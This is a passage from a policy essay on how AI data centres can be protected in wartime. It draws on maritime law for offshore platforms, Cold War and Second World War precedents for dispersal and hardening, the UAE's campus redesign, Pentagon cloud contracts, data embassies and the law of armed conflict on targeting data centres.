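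A flag helps protect a data centre at sea in peacetime. In war, if the data centre is registered in one of the warring countries, the enemy can lawfully seize it as a prize anywhere outside neutral waters. A neutral flag is safer, but a neutral ship can lose its protection by helping one side's armed forces, and analysing military intelligence would probably count.

### In the owner's own waters

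A platform in the territorial sea of its owner's country is the simplest case. HiCloud's pods, in shallow Chinese waters off Shanghai, are close to this case. The coastal state is sovereign over such a structure, so it hardly matters whether the law calls it a ship or an installation. The state's coast guard and navy would defend the platform, and a foreign state that tried to take it would be attacking the country itself.

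Putting a data centre at sea does little to protect it from seizure. Sutton notes in *Offshore Data Centre* that the Shanghai site's transformer platform is visible in satellite images, and the government can take over the pods as easily as a building on land.

If the owner is foreign, the platform is in the same position as a data centre on the host's soil. A converted cargo ship in a foreign port can leave, but only with the port's consent. Courts in most ports can also arrest a ship over its owner's unpaid debts, a risk that buildings don't face.

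### In another country's economic zone

Suppose an American company moors a 12-megawatt wind platform, with servers inside, 50 nautical miles off another country's coast. The platform is an installation in that country's exclusive economic zone, so the company needs the country's permission, and the platform falls under the country's exclusive jurisdiction, including its customs, tax and safety laws. The coastal state could board, shut down or requisition the platform, and the United States would have no competing jurisdiction there.

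The owner could not lawfully hide the platform either, because Article 60 requires notice of its construction and permanent warning of its presence. The coastal state may declare a safety zone around it, normally of up to 500 metres. The zone helps to prevent collisions, but a boat at 20 knots would cross 500 metres in about 49 seconds, leaving almost no time to stop an attack.

The company might prefer to call its platform a ship, since the coastal state would then have much less power over it. The Convention defines neither "ship" nor "installation". McDonough Monroy, a legal scholar at Ghent University, thinks that a barge able to navigate, alone or with help from other vessels, could arguably be a ship. National laws differ, and Canadian law counts a craft as a ship "whether self-propelled or not", according to Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*.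 The engineless barge that Seatrium has designed might therefore qualify there. A coastal state would have good reason to call a structure that stays moored for ten years an installation, and would have patrol boats nearby to enforce that view.

Panthalassa's nodes run on wave power, so they need the coastal state's permission whenever they operate in a foreign EEZ, where the energy of the water belongs to that state. They would need it even if they were ships.

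It is less clear who would defend the platform. The coastal state may protect it but has no duty under the Convention to fight for it, and might not go to war over an attack on a foreign company's servers 50 miles offshore. The owner's government could send a warship, since foreign navies may sail in the EEZ, but the ship would be guarding a platform under another state's jurisdiction.

The rules that protect foreign ships also make it hard to prosecute their crews for damage. In December 2024 the tanker Eagle S, registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor for 90 kilometres and was accused of cutting a power cable between Finland and Estonia. Lloyd's List reports that a Helsinki court ruled it had no jurisdiction over the officers, although the ship was in Finland's exclusive economic zone at the time. Prosecutors had charged the officers with negligence, not sabotage, and have appealed.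 If the ruling stands, the country next to an offshore data centre may be unable to try a foreign crew that cuts the centre's cable.

### An uncrewed node on the high seas

Panthalassa wants its nodes to work hundreds of miles from any coast, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026). A node more than 200 nautical miles out would usually be on the high seas, beyond any coastal state's authority.

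It is unsettled whether a drifting data centre would legally be a ship. It steers itself and moves under its own power, but carries no people or cargo. Fletcher and colleagues compared the policies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and found that all five treat uncrewed craft as ships in at least some situations. Britain alone registered 23 such craft in 2021. However, Fletcher and colleagues do not think there is enough agreement worldwide to make this a rule of customary law. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has adopted a safety code for autonomous ships that took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. But the code is voluntary and covers cargo ships, so it does not settle the status of a drifting data centre.

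If the node is a registered ship, normally only its flag state may board it. If it is an installation, McDonough Monroy infers from the Convention that the state that put it there has jurisdiction, but the rules are much less developed than those for ships. If it is an unregistered ship, any warship may board it, and countries that share the American view may then seize it. Registration is cheap compared with the roughly $10 million of equipment a node carries, so owners have good reason to register.

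Uncrewed nodes raise problems that the Convention's drafters did not foresee. A warship that visits a ship of doubtful nationality is supposed to check the ship's papers first, but a node has nobody aboard to produce them. A coastal state that pursues a ship out of its EEZ for breaking the law must first give a signal that can be seen or heard from the ship, and it is not obvious how to do that when the operator is in Oregon. Clear markings and a way for warships to contact the operator would make honest mistakes less likely, but would not stop a state acting in bad faith.

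States have already taken uncrewed craft that had stronger legal protection than a commercial node would have. China seized an American navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and Iran seized two uncrewed American vessels in 2022 and later released them. The United States regards its navy's uncrewed craft as immune from foreign authority. Fletcher and colleagues warn that a state can argue the Convention does not protect such craft if it doesn't recognise them as ships.

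Private thieves would have no such argument. If the node is a ship, robbing it on the high seas is piracy, and any state may arrest the robbers, but only one with forces nearby could do so. The flag state is the node's only formal protector, and a country such as the Marshall Islands can go to court but cannot send a fleet. The United States could better protect nodes under its flag, but it would not escort every one. As with missile attacks, the nodes' best protection is that each holds too little to be worth the effort. That protection would fail if each node carried a readable copy of a frontier model's weights, because a rival would need to seize only one.

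### Del Complex

A 2023 proposal went further by doing without any state. On 30 October that year, President Biden issued an order that would have made companies report the training of very powerful AI models. An organisation called Del Complex then announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a barge with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would float in international waters, beyond the reach of regulators. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* describes plans for a permanent population, a private security force and recognition as a sovereign state.

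The barge was almost certainly fiction. Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation", and its website showed what looked like AI-generated images of people eating with gigantic fork-spoons. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* found that Del Complex was not a real AI company and traced the project to Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer who had promoted it. Crispin answered questions only in character, so he never confirmed that the project was satire. Data Center Dynamics' *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations* says only that it may have been. The announcement had more than 2.2 million views, and many people believed it. McDonough Monroy analysed it as a real company's plan.

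His legal analysis is sound even though the barge did not exist. No state has ever recognised Sealand, a disused platform off the English coast that its occupants declared independent, and he sees no reason why one would recognise a barge. Without recognition or a flag, the barge would have been stateless, and any navy could have boarded it. Its guards would have faced warships, and no government would have protested on their behalf. The American authorities might not have needed to send a ship if the company's managers and money were still on land.

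## How other strategic assets have been protected

The attacks on data centres in 2026 provide only a few months of evidence, but governments have spent much longer trying to protect missiles, submarines, aircraft and factories. Some of these assets only have to survive until someone needs them, while others have to keep working under attack, as data centres do.

### 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters

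By the late 1970s, Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten American ones in their silos, the concrete shafts that house them. In September 1979 President Carter therefore chose to move new missiles, called MX, among a larger number of shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters held them. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes the plan in detail.

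The Air Force would have built 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah for 200 missiles. Each missile would have had its own cluster of 23 shelters, roughly 1.6 kilometres apart, and a large truck would have moved the missile and 22 decoys among them. If the Soviet Union could not tell the missile from the decoys, it would have had to attack all 23 shelters to be sure of destroying the missile.

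The decoys had to fool every kind of sensor. For instance, they might have needed the right amount and arrangement of metal so that a metal detector could not tell them from a missile. OTA considered this equivalent to developing a new technology. It also warned that a single Soviet breakthrough, such as a way to locate the missiles by satellite, would make all of them fairly easy to attack.

The plan also required more shelters than the Soviet Union had warheads to spare. The table shows what it would have taken for 100 missiles to survive an attack.

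| Soviet warheads aimed at the shelters | Missiles | Shelters | Estimated cost (1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 200 | 4,600 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 (possible by 1990) | 360 | 8,250 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,000 (possible by 1995) | 550 | 12,500 | $82.6 billion |

In the second row, 7,000 warheads, each with an 85 per cent chance of destroying its target, would destroy 5,950 of the 8,250 shelters. One in 23 of the remaining 2,300 shelters would hold a missile, so 100 missiles would survive. If the Soviet Union had fired 7,000 warheads at the original 4,600 shelters, only about 17 missiles would have survived. The United States would also have had to start building the extra shelters years before it knew how many warheads it faced.

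Interceptors could have made the deception more effective. A hidden defence unit in each cluster would have protected only the shelter with the real missile, by shooting down the first warhead aimed at it. The Soviet Union would not have known which shelter that was, so it would have had to aim two warheads at every shelter. This would have had the same effect as doubling the number of shelters, at a cost of $10 billion to $15 billion. However, the unit would have had to work among nuclear explosions, and the United States would have had to amend or leave its treaty limiting missile defences. An owner of several similar data centres could use interceptors in the same way if it kept secret which site was training its best model.

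President Reagan abandoned the shelters on 2 October 1981. The GAO, Congress's auditor, had reported that year that nobody could yet predict how many shelters the system would need or what it would cost. Construction would have torn up about 520 square kilometres and might have ruined many times that area of grazing land. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* notes that much of the criticism was about the basing scheme, and that the new administration had its own doubts and set up a panel in March 1981 to review the alternatives. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing silos, and nobody ever tested whether the shelter scheme would have fooled the Soviet Union.

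### Submarines

A ballistic-missile submarine is hard to detect, moves all the time and can listen for orders without transmitting. OTA considered putting the MX on small submarines that would stay 1,600 to 2,400 kilometres from the American coast, and judged them highly survivable. Keeping 100 missiles ready at sea would have cost about as much as the original shelter plan, and the cost would not have risen with the number of Soviet warheads. The first submarine would have been protected as soon as it sailed, whereas the shelters would have given little protection until there were enough of them. But American shipyards were already behind schedule, so the first submarines were unlikely before 1990.

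No country is known to have sunk another's ballistic missile submarine, but no major war has tested them. Earlier submarines did lose their protection in war. In the spring of 1943, Allied ships and long-range aircraft with radar inflicted catastrophic losses on German submarines, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). Those submarines had to surface regularly. Germany designed new types that could stay underwater for long periods, but only eight became operational before the war ended.

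OTA found no scientific basis for predicting a similar breakthrough against modern submarines, but could not rule one out. One might endanger the small submarines and the Navy's existing missile fleet at the same time, and building more boats would not prevent that. A wave-powered data centre like those Panthalassa plans is more like a submarine of 1943 than a modern one, because it floats at the surface and transmits constantly.

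### Iraq's mobile launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 86 Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many from large trucks. Coalition aircraft carried out about 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's ballistic missiles, and their crews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study the US Air Force commissioned, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one, according to an extract in FRONTLINE's *SS-1 Scud*. According to a US Department of Defense account, most, and possibly all, of the launchers reported hit were decoys, other vehicles, or objects that looked like launchers to the aircraft's sensors.

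The launchers survived because they left quickly. A crew could drive eight kilometres in the ten minutes after a launch, according to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, so an aircraft might have to search about 200 square kilometres. After an hour at the same speed, the area would be about 7,300 square kilometres. Iraq had also prepared launch sites and hiding places that the Coalition had not found before the war, and it fired more than 80 per cent of the missiles at night. Patrolling aircrews saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases. In the movement formula, the launchers' stays were shorter than the time the Coalition needed to strike.

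The hunt may still have reduced the number of launches. Iraq fired an average of 14.7 missiles a week, fewer than in its 1988 missile campaign against Iranian cities, and the rate generally declined during the war. Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* quotes an Air Force report that credits the air attacks with a dramatic reduction in launches, though the launches never stopped. If so, Iraq preserved its launchers partly by using them less often.

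A Scud crew revealed its position only for the few minutes when satellites could detect the heat of its rocket, and it could then hide for days. A container full of AI chips gives off heat for as long as the chips are running, so it could hide in the same way only if it did almost no computing.

### Aircraft on many airfields

The US Air Force now plans to spread its aircraft over many smaller airfields in wartime instead of relying on a few large bases, a practice it calls Agile Combat Employment. Small teams refuel and rearm the aircraft, which move on before the enemy can strike. The enemy has to watch and attack more places, but the Air Force has to get fuel, weapons and spare parts to all of them. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Air Force's Implementation of Logistics Requirements* (2026) examined whether it can do so in the Indo-Pacific, but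 the findings are classified.

In an older calculation, OTA also estimated the cost of carrying MX missiles on large aircraft that would take off at the first warning of an attack. If the Soviet Union destroyed every airfield where they could refuel, the President would have five or six hours to launch the missiles before losing the ability to use them. Building up to 4,600 extra airfields would have cost $10 billion to $30 billion, and a plausible Soviet build-up in the 1990s would have required so many more that they would have almost filled the continental United States. Keeping the aircraft in the air continuously would have cost $80 billion to $100 billion over ten years.

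Relocatable compute has the same difficulty. An enemy that can't find a container may still be able to destroy the grid connections that power it.

### German aircraft factories

Germany's aircraft factories had to keep running during the war because the air force kept needing new planes. After American bombers attacked targets deep inside Germany for several days running in February 1944, the government ordered the whole industry to disperse. Officials planned to divide the work of 27 main plants among 729 small ones and had set up about 300 by the end of the war, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). Several sites made each part, so bombers could no longer stop production by destroying one site.

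Germany built 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. Allied intelligence had lost track of so many plants that it expected only 22,440. But dispersing its factories was only part of the reason Germany built more. It had planned the increase before the heaviest raids, and most of its aircraft factories had been working a single shift. In theory, it could have lost half of them and made just as many planes by running the other half for two shifts. AI data centres already run day and night, so their owners could not make up for lost sites by running the others for longer.

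The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that bombing reduced German aircraft production by about 18,000 between July 1943 and December 1944, a period in which Germany built 53,000. About half of that loss came from damage to the plants and half from dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. Dispersal therefore reduced output by about 9,000 aircraft, or 13 per cent of the 71,000 that Germany could have built without the bombing. The Survey estimates that total losses would probably have been as large or larger if the plants had not been dispersed. Dispersal may have saved few aircraft overall, if any, though nobody can check what would have happened without it.

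The head of the industry's main committee thought dispersal required 20 per cent more workers, including people to move, inspect and keep track of parts. It also left too few managers and technical staff at each site. The aircraft maker Junkers spent about 50 million Reichsmarks on dispersal, and moving its engine production into tunnels delayed output by three months.

Attacks on transport eventually did more damage to Germany's dispersed aircraft production than attacks on the factories. Factories several hundred miles apart sometimes made sections of the same aircraft, which were then sent elsewhere for assembly. The Allies attacked the railways and canals heavily from September 1944, and the number of freight cars loaded on German railways fell from about 900,000 a week in August to 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Undamaged assembly plants could not get engines. A training run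 divided between sites depends on its network links in a similar way, though less so with methods like DiLoCo, in which sites communicate less often.

Some of the cheapest factories were the best protected. Messerschmitt put up wooden buildings under the treetops in forests and painted the roofs green. The Allies never discovered the exact location of any of them, though they found finished jets beside the motorway that served as a runway. One forest factory took two months to build and cost 700,000 Reichsmarks. An underground plant cost nearly six times as much, had less than half the working space and was still unfinished after ten months.

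Underground factories also depended on outside supplies. The engine maker Daimler-Benz moved part of its production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp air damaged the machine tools. On 23 March 1945, bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge and damaged the mine's power cables, main water plant and access road. Inside the mine, only a few rocks came loose. The managers concluded that working underground was "a hopeless undertaking" unless the factory had, among other things, its own power and water. A buried data centre would need its own power and water even more than an engine factory did.

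### Oil, electricity and telephones

Germany could not easily disperse its synthetic oil plants because they were vast and complex. The largest, Leuna, had a smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. Bombers first hit it on 12 May 1944, and several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. The bombers came back on 28 May, and the cycle of repair and attack continued for months. The Allies flew 6,552 bomber sorties against Leuna in 22 attacks. From the first attack to the end of the war, the plant's output averaged 9 per cent of capacity.

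The German synthetic fuel plant at Leuna is probably the closest precedent for a large, well-defended AI campus in a long war. Its guns and repair crews forced the Allies to drop an enormous number of bombs, but could not keep it producing. Aviation fuel output from Germany's synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September.

The Allies spared Germany's power stations, apart from isolated raids, partly because they believed that the grid could make up for losses in one region with electricity from another. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded after the war that they had been wrong, because the grid had hardly any spare capacity and 95 large plants supplied more than half of the electricity. The Survey judged that losing those plants would have had serious effects and that repairs would have been slow. The Allies never bombed Ford's truck factory in Cologne,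 but its output fell sharply when they destroyed its suppliers and its source of power.

Iraq's telephone and data network survived bombing much better in 1991. It combined buried cables, fixed and mobile radio relays, and fibre-optic lines. If a bomb destroyed the building above a fibre-optic junction, the line underneath often still worked. The Gulf War Air Power Survey found that the Coalition never completely cut Baghdad off from its army in Kuwait, and that Saddam Hussein was apparently able to order a withdrawal on 25 February. The Coalition may not have wanted to cut every link, since it could gather intelligence by listening to them.

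The network could lose most of its capacity and still do its main job, because orders to a mostly dug-in army need very little bandwidth. An AI company that lost 95 per cent of its chips could still answer a few important requests, but it could not serve millions of users or train a large model.

### How data centres compare

Entries without figures in this table are rough judgements.

| Asset | Power drawn | Need to communicate | Ease of moving | Value while idle | Time to replace |
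|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden MX missile | Little | Receives orders | By truck, within its cluster | Full | Years |
| Missile submarine | Makes its own | Mostly listens | Always moving | Full | Years |
| Scud launcher | Little | Receives orders | Eight kilometres in ten minutes | High | Months or more |
| Combat aircraft | Carries its own fuel | Orders, plus deliveries of fuel and weapons | Flies to another airfield | High if ready to fly | Years |
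| Aircraft factory | Moderate, from the grid | Constant deliveries of parts | Weeks or months | Low | Two months for a forest factory |
| Power grid | Supplies others | Constant connection to users | Almost none | Low | Up to four years or more for a transformer |
| Large AI data centre | Up to about 1,250 megawatts | Constant for inference | Almost none | Low | 122 days at best, typically 18 to 36 months |

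A missile serves most of its purpose while it sits in its shelter, because it still deters an enemy, but a data centre produces nothing while its owner has it switched off to hide it. How far that kind of deterrence applies to AI is a separate question.

The MX shell game would also be poor value for protecting compute. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, a 100-megawatt data centre has about $2.6 billion of servers and network equipment, in buildings and on land worth $1.2 billion. Twenty-two empty copies of the site would cost about $26 billion, ten times as much as the machines they protected. The empty sites would also have to give off heat, or an infrared satellite might show which site was working.

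Factories and power grids are a better match, because they also need constant supplies and lose output as soon as they stop. In some ways, though, a data centre is more vulnerable than a wartime German factory. Heavy machine tools often survived when the building collapsed on them, but fire ruined their motors and electrical controls, and a rack of AI chips is made up entirely of electrical equipment. Manufacturers could also use stored parts when production stopped, whereas an AI company cannot stockpile answers to questions that its users have not asked yet. American raids on Schweinfurt in 1943 cut output at Germany's main ball-bearing centre to 35 per cent of its earlier level, but manufacturers had enough bearings in store, and found enough substitutes, to prevent any measurable effect on essential war production.

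Data centres have one advantage over German factories, which had to send master tools between plants to keep their parts identical, a task that became difficult as transport failed. An AI company can send the same model to every site in minutes and run it wherever it has enough chips.

### Stored weights and reserve chips

The comparison with hidden missiles works well for copies of model weights. A copy on a disk in a vault needs no power or network link. MX planners wanted 100 missiles to survive, but an AI developer needs only one copy to survive. If it keeps 20 copies in different places and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one does. The main drawback is the added risk of theft.

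Racks of reserve chips stored unpowered in a warehouse give off no heat, look like other freight, and can be moved by lorry without interrupting any work. But to use them, the owner needs a building with enough power and cooling ready, just as a dispersed aircraft needs an airfield. If that building is easy to find, an enemy can destroy it before the chips arrive.

A reserve of 100,000 chips would also tie up at least $4 billion. The chips would age quickly and the owner would have to keep replacing them, whereas a missile can remain useful in its silo for decades.

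## How governments are planning to protect compute

### The UAE's five-gigawatt campus

Before the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates planned to build five gigawatts of AI data centres on one 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials began to review the plan soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states. By September 2026, the plan was likely to change to a network of data centres across the country, four anonymous sources told Reuters.

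UAE officials are considering dispersing data centres, building some underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', inside mountains, which the country has only in the north and north-east. Three sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Parts of Dubai's new airport may also go underground, according to Warner's *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (2026).

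The developer, an AI company called G42 that is controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. Both accounts could be true, because the redesign mostly concerns later phases. Two of the sources expected the first gigawatt, the $30 billion Stargate UAE project, to go ahead with some added protection against air attack. In December, G42's data centre company, Khazna, finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and began preparing the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

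Even if the whole redesign goes ahead, a fifth of the planned compute will be on a site that Iran has threatened and marked on a map.

Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable. Splitting the other four gigawatts among four sites would make each about as big as the largest data centres in the world today. Forty sites of 100 megawatts would be much harder to destroy, but each would need its own power, cooling and guards. Either way, every site would be within range of Iranian attack and depend on the Gulf's undersea cables.

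Some people in Washington concluded from the strikes that AI work should move out of the Gulf altogether. Soliman (2026) disputes this in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* and rejects the belief that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

### Building underground

The best-known argument against burying AI data centres is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They say that building a state's largest AI project deep underground to shield it from hypersonic missiles would take three to five times as long as usual and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be harder, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Spies and hackers could still get in,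 and saboteurs would have years to interfere with the construction.

The passage cites no source for its time and cost estimates, but other figures allow a rough check of the time. Three to five times the typical 18 to 36 months would be four and a half to 15 years. For a project as fast as Colossus 1, it would be only 12 to 20 months. The longer estimates would be a serious problem for AI. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would grow 64-fold in five years. A bunker designed to match today's largest site would then, if it took five years to build, open with one sixty-fourth of the largest site's power.

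The cost estimate is plausible for a very large project. By Epoch AI's figures, five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion above ground. It would cost about $310 billion underground if burial tripled the cost of the land, buildings and utility works (an assumption made only for illustration). But on the same assumption, burying 100 megawatts would cost about $6.2 billion instead of $3.8 billion, which a rich state could afford for its most important work.

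Companies and governments in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centres in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, according to Reuters. These sites show that servers can run underground, but they are weak evidence about cost because the spaces already existed. None is known to come near a gigawatt. Germany's wartime underground plants suggest that new excavation is expensive, but comparing them with wooden forest factories exaggerates the extra cost of burying a modern data centre.

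An attacker could stop a buried data centre by hitting its outside power supply or cooling equipment, as bombers cut off Daimler-Benz's mine. But the owner would keep the chips, which are the most expensive part and very hard to replace in wartime. The UAE's idea of putting only its most sensitive data inside mountains therefore makes more sense than burying the whole campus.

### Herzinger's case for dispersal

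Herzinger, Microsoft's defence policy lead for Asia, thinks governments should focus less on fortifying data centres and more on being able to move the work done in them. He calls this "digital strategic depth". The Soviet Union had strategic depth in the Second World War because it could retreat over a huge territory while it rebuilt its forces. Herzinger argues that missiles, drones and hackers have made distance less protective, and that a state can now get some of the same benefit by spreading its data and computing over many places and legal systems. It also needs to be able to shift work quickly between sites and change suppliers.

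He is sceptical of governments that respond to the threat by building a national data centre. It remains a fixed target with limited spare capacity, however well they defend it. He thinks laws that force data to stay in the country make the problem worse, because they reduce the data's chances of survival and raise costs.

Herzinger says the AWS strikes support his view because customers kept working by moving to other regions. But he wrote in July 2026, before AWS gave up on data stored only in Bahrain. His argument is also much weaker for training the largest models than for records and online services.

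Microsoft's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims but not to dismiss them. If sites fail independently, spreading computing across more of them makes losing them all at once less likely, which supports his case.

### The Pentagon's 400-mile rule

Herzinger's main example is the Pentagon's next cloud contract, which requires distant sites on separate power grids. This rule predates the strikes of 2026. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, for the existing contract awarded in 2022, already includes it. Each provider must have at least three data centres that can operate independently, and two of them must meet the rule on distance and grids and be inside American customs territory. Every data centre must also be able to copy services and take over automatically, which would have prevented much of Kakao's trouble in 2022.

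The new contract is larger and puts more emphasis on computing near the front. The final solicitation for its main part, released in September, sets a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). The current contract's ceiling is $9 billion. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026) reports that the draft asked for portable and vehicle-mounted machines and modular data centres, all able to keep working when communications are poor. Only American cloud giants may bid for the main part, MeriTalk reports.

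A provider could satisfy the distance rule in the Pentagon's old contract with two data centres next to each other and a third 400 miles away. That would protect the Pentagon from a regional blackout, but not from an enemy able to make three raids in four days, as Ukraine did against Yandex. The UAE's planned network could not meet the rule without a site abroad, because no two places in the country are 400 miles apart.

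Spreading work over several providers is harder than spreading it over several sites. Four companies can take orders under the current contract, but Amazon has received 55 per cent of the roughly $1 billion in orders, according to Washington Technology. A fault in Amazon's software could therefore affect more than half of this work, wherever the servers are.

The United States has done less to protect data centres outside such contracts. The American Security Project notes that they are not one of the country's 16 official critical infrastructure sectors, so no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack. In July 2025 the government promised high-security standards for military and intelligence data centres, but it had not produced them by June 2026. No law defines what the government must do to protect privately owned American data centres abroad, so an American company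 in the Gulf cannot be sure whether anyone but the host state would defend its site.

### Government data abroad

During Russia's attack, Ukraine's data and important military software were held on cloud systems outside the country, according to Herzinger. Russia would have had to attack another state to destroy those copies. Ukraine still needed working communications to use them, but a broken cable or antenna is usually easier to replace than destroyed data.

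Estonia had made a similar arrangement in peacetime. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 raised the question of what would happen to Estonia's digital records in an invasion, according to Euronews (2019). In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy", a room of Estonian-controlled servers in a Luxembourg data centre. As in an ordinary embassy, the host's officials may not enter without permission. The two countries needed a special treaty because the Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, was "not sufficient" for hosting data, according to the agreement. The servers can run Estonia's most critical services as well as store backups, according to e-Estonia, the government's website on its digital services.

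Monaco followed with its own agreement in 2021. The country covers about two square kilometres, so it cannot put a second site at a safe distance within its borders.

A data embassy makes the host state less likely to seize the servers. Its legal immunity does not bind an outside attacker, but anyone who bombed Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg would be attacking a NATO member.

Such a room could hold a country's model weights and enough chips to answer essential government requests. Extending the idea to a gigawatt campus would be much harder, because the campus would still depend on the host's electricity and water, even though the host's police would have to stay outside the fence. A treaty could oblige the host to keep supplying both, but the owner could do little if the host broke it.

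### When a provider cuts off a customer

In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from some of its cloud services. The unit had reportedly used servers in the Netherlands to store intelligence such as intercepted Palestinian phone calls, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The servers were undamaged, and spreading the data over more of Microsoft's sites would not have prevented the cutoff, because Microsoft controlled access to all of them.

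The strongest argument for national control is that a company may withdraw its services because of a court case, public criticism or an order from its own government. Losing those services could harm a customer at war as much as a missile strike.

Herzinger accepts the danger and recommends protective contracts, several suppliers, and data that customers can easily move. He also says that encryption lets a government control its data without storing it at home. But encryption only controls who can read the data, and a provider could still shut down the machines. Using several suppliers helps only if they are independent, and the four companies on the Pentagon's current contract are all American. That is no problem for the Pentagon, but if another government spread its work over the same four, a single order from Washington would cut it off from all of them.

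Even if the UAE owned every building on its campus, this dependence would remain, because the United States could refuse to supply the next generation of chips. To get Nvidia chips and other American technology for the campus, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. A government that keeps everything at home takes on other risks, as the Daejeon fire showed.

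A government can limit both dangers by making sure its essential services can run at home and keeping up-to-date copies abroad under a treaty. This means paying for some capacity twice, which is realistic for tax records and military maps but hardly for a frontier training site.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

If governments spread military work over commercial data centres, they may also change which buildings an enemy can legally attack. The law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on civilian objects and sets two conditions for a military objective:

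- By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but Just Security explains that the same rules bind them as customary law.

A data centre meets the first condition if it processes military intelligence or helps to plan operations, but not if it stores only the staff records of civilian park rangers. The particular site has to be doing military work or be about to, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. Having trained a military model before the war is not enough either, though the site could still be a lawful target if it is updating that model or training the next one.

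If there is doubt about whether a building is a military target, the attacker must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the AWS strikes were meant to identify how the data centres supported the enemy's military, but the law requires an attacker to establish this before striking.

Nobody has published evidence that any armed force used the sites Iran hit. American rules generally keep the military's cloud data inside the United States or on its bases, which makes it less likely that sensitive work was there. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that too little is known to judge the strikes if the sites did. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian attacks "likely war crimes".

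### Civilian servers in the same building

Once an attacker has identified a military objective, Article 57 still requires it to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, including in its choice of weapons and targets. Under the article's proportionality rule, it must also call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

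States disagree about how to apply these rules to a building with both military and civilian servers. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. Damage to the civilian servers then doesn't count as civilian harm, though harm to people in the building and damage to neighbouring property still do. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many others hold that an attacker must count damage to the civilian servers too. On this view, the attacker might have to hit only one hall, or use a cyberattack to cut off the military users, if either is feasible.

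The law is also unsettled on whether losing data or a service counts as harm. Lawyers agree that inconvenience doesn't count, so people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts would not enter the calculation unless they suffered physically, for instance from severe hunger. Injuries caused by the loss of a medical service would count if the attacker could foresee them. The failure of blood sugar monitoring after the Yandex strikes might be such a case, but an attacker seldom knows which services run in a given building.

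Backups strengthen the case for dispersal. If an army keeps the same data at five sites, destroying one gives the enemy a smaller advantage than destroying the only copy would, and a smaller advantage can justify less civilian harm. This helps civilians most under the Red Cross view, because the American and Israeli view gives no weight to the civilian servers in the building.

### Keeping military work separate

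Under Article 58, defending governments must also do what is feasible to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military objectives away from them.

Suppose an army needs 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and a country has ten 100-megawatt commercial data centres, each serving a million people. If the army rents 10 megawatts in each, all ten can become lawful targets, and ten million people depend on them. If it builds one 100-megawatt data centre of its own, no civilians depend on it, but one successful attack can destroy all the army's compute. Ten army sites of 10 megawatts would protect both the army and the civilians, but they would cost more, and the army could not borrow spare capacity from civilian customers in an emergency.

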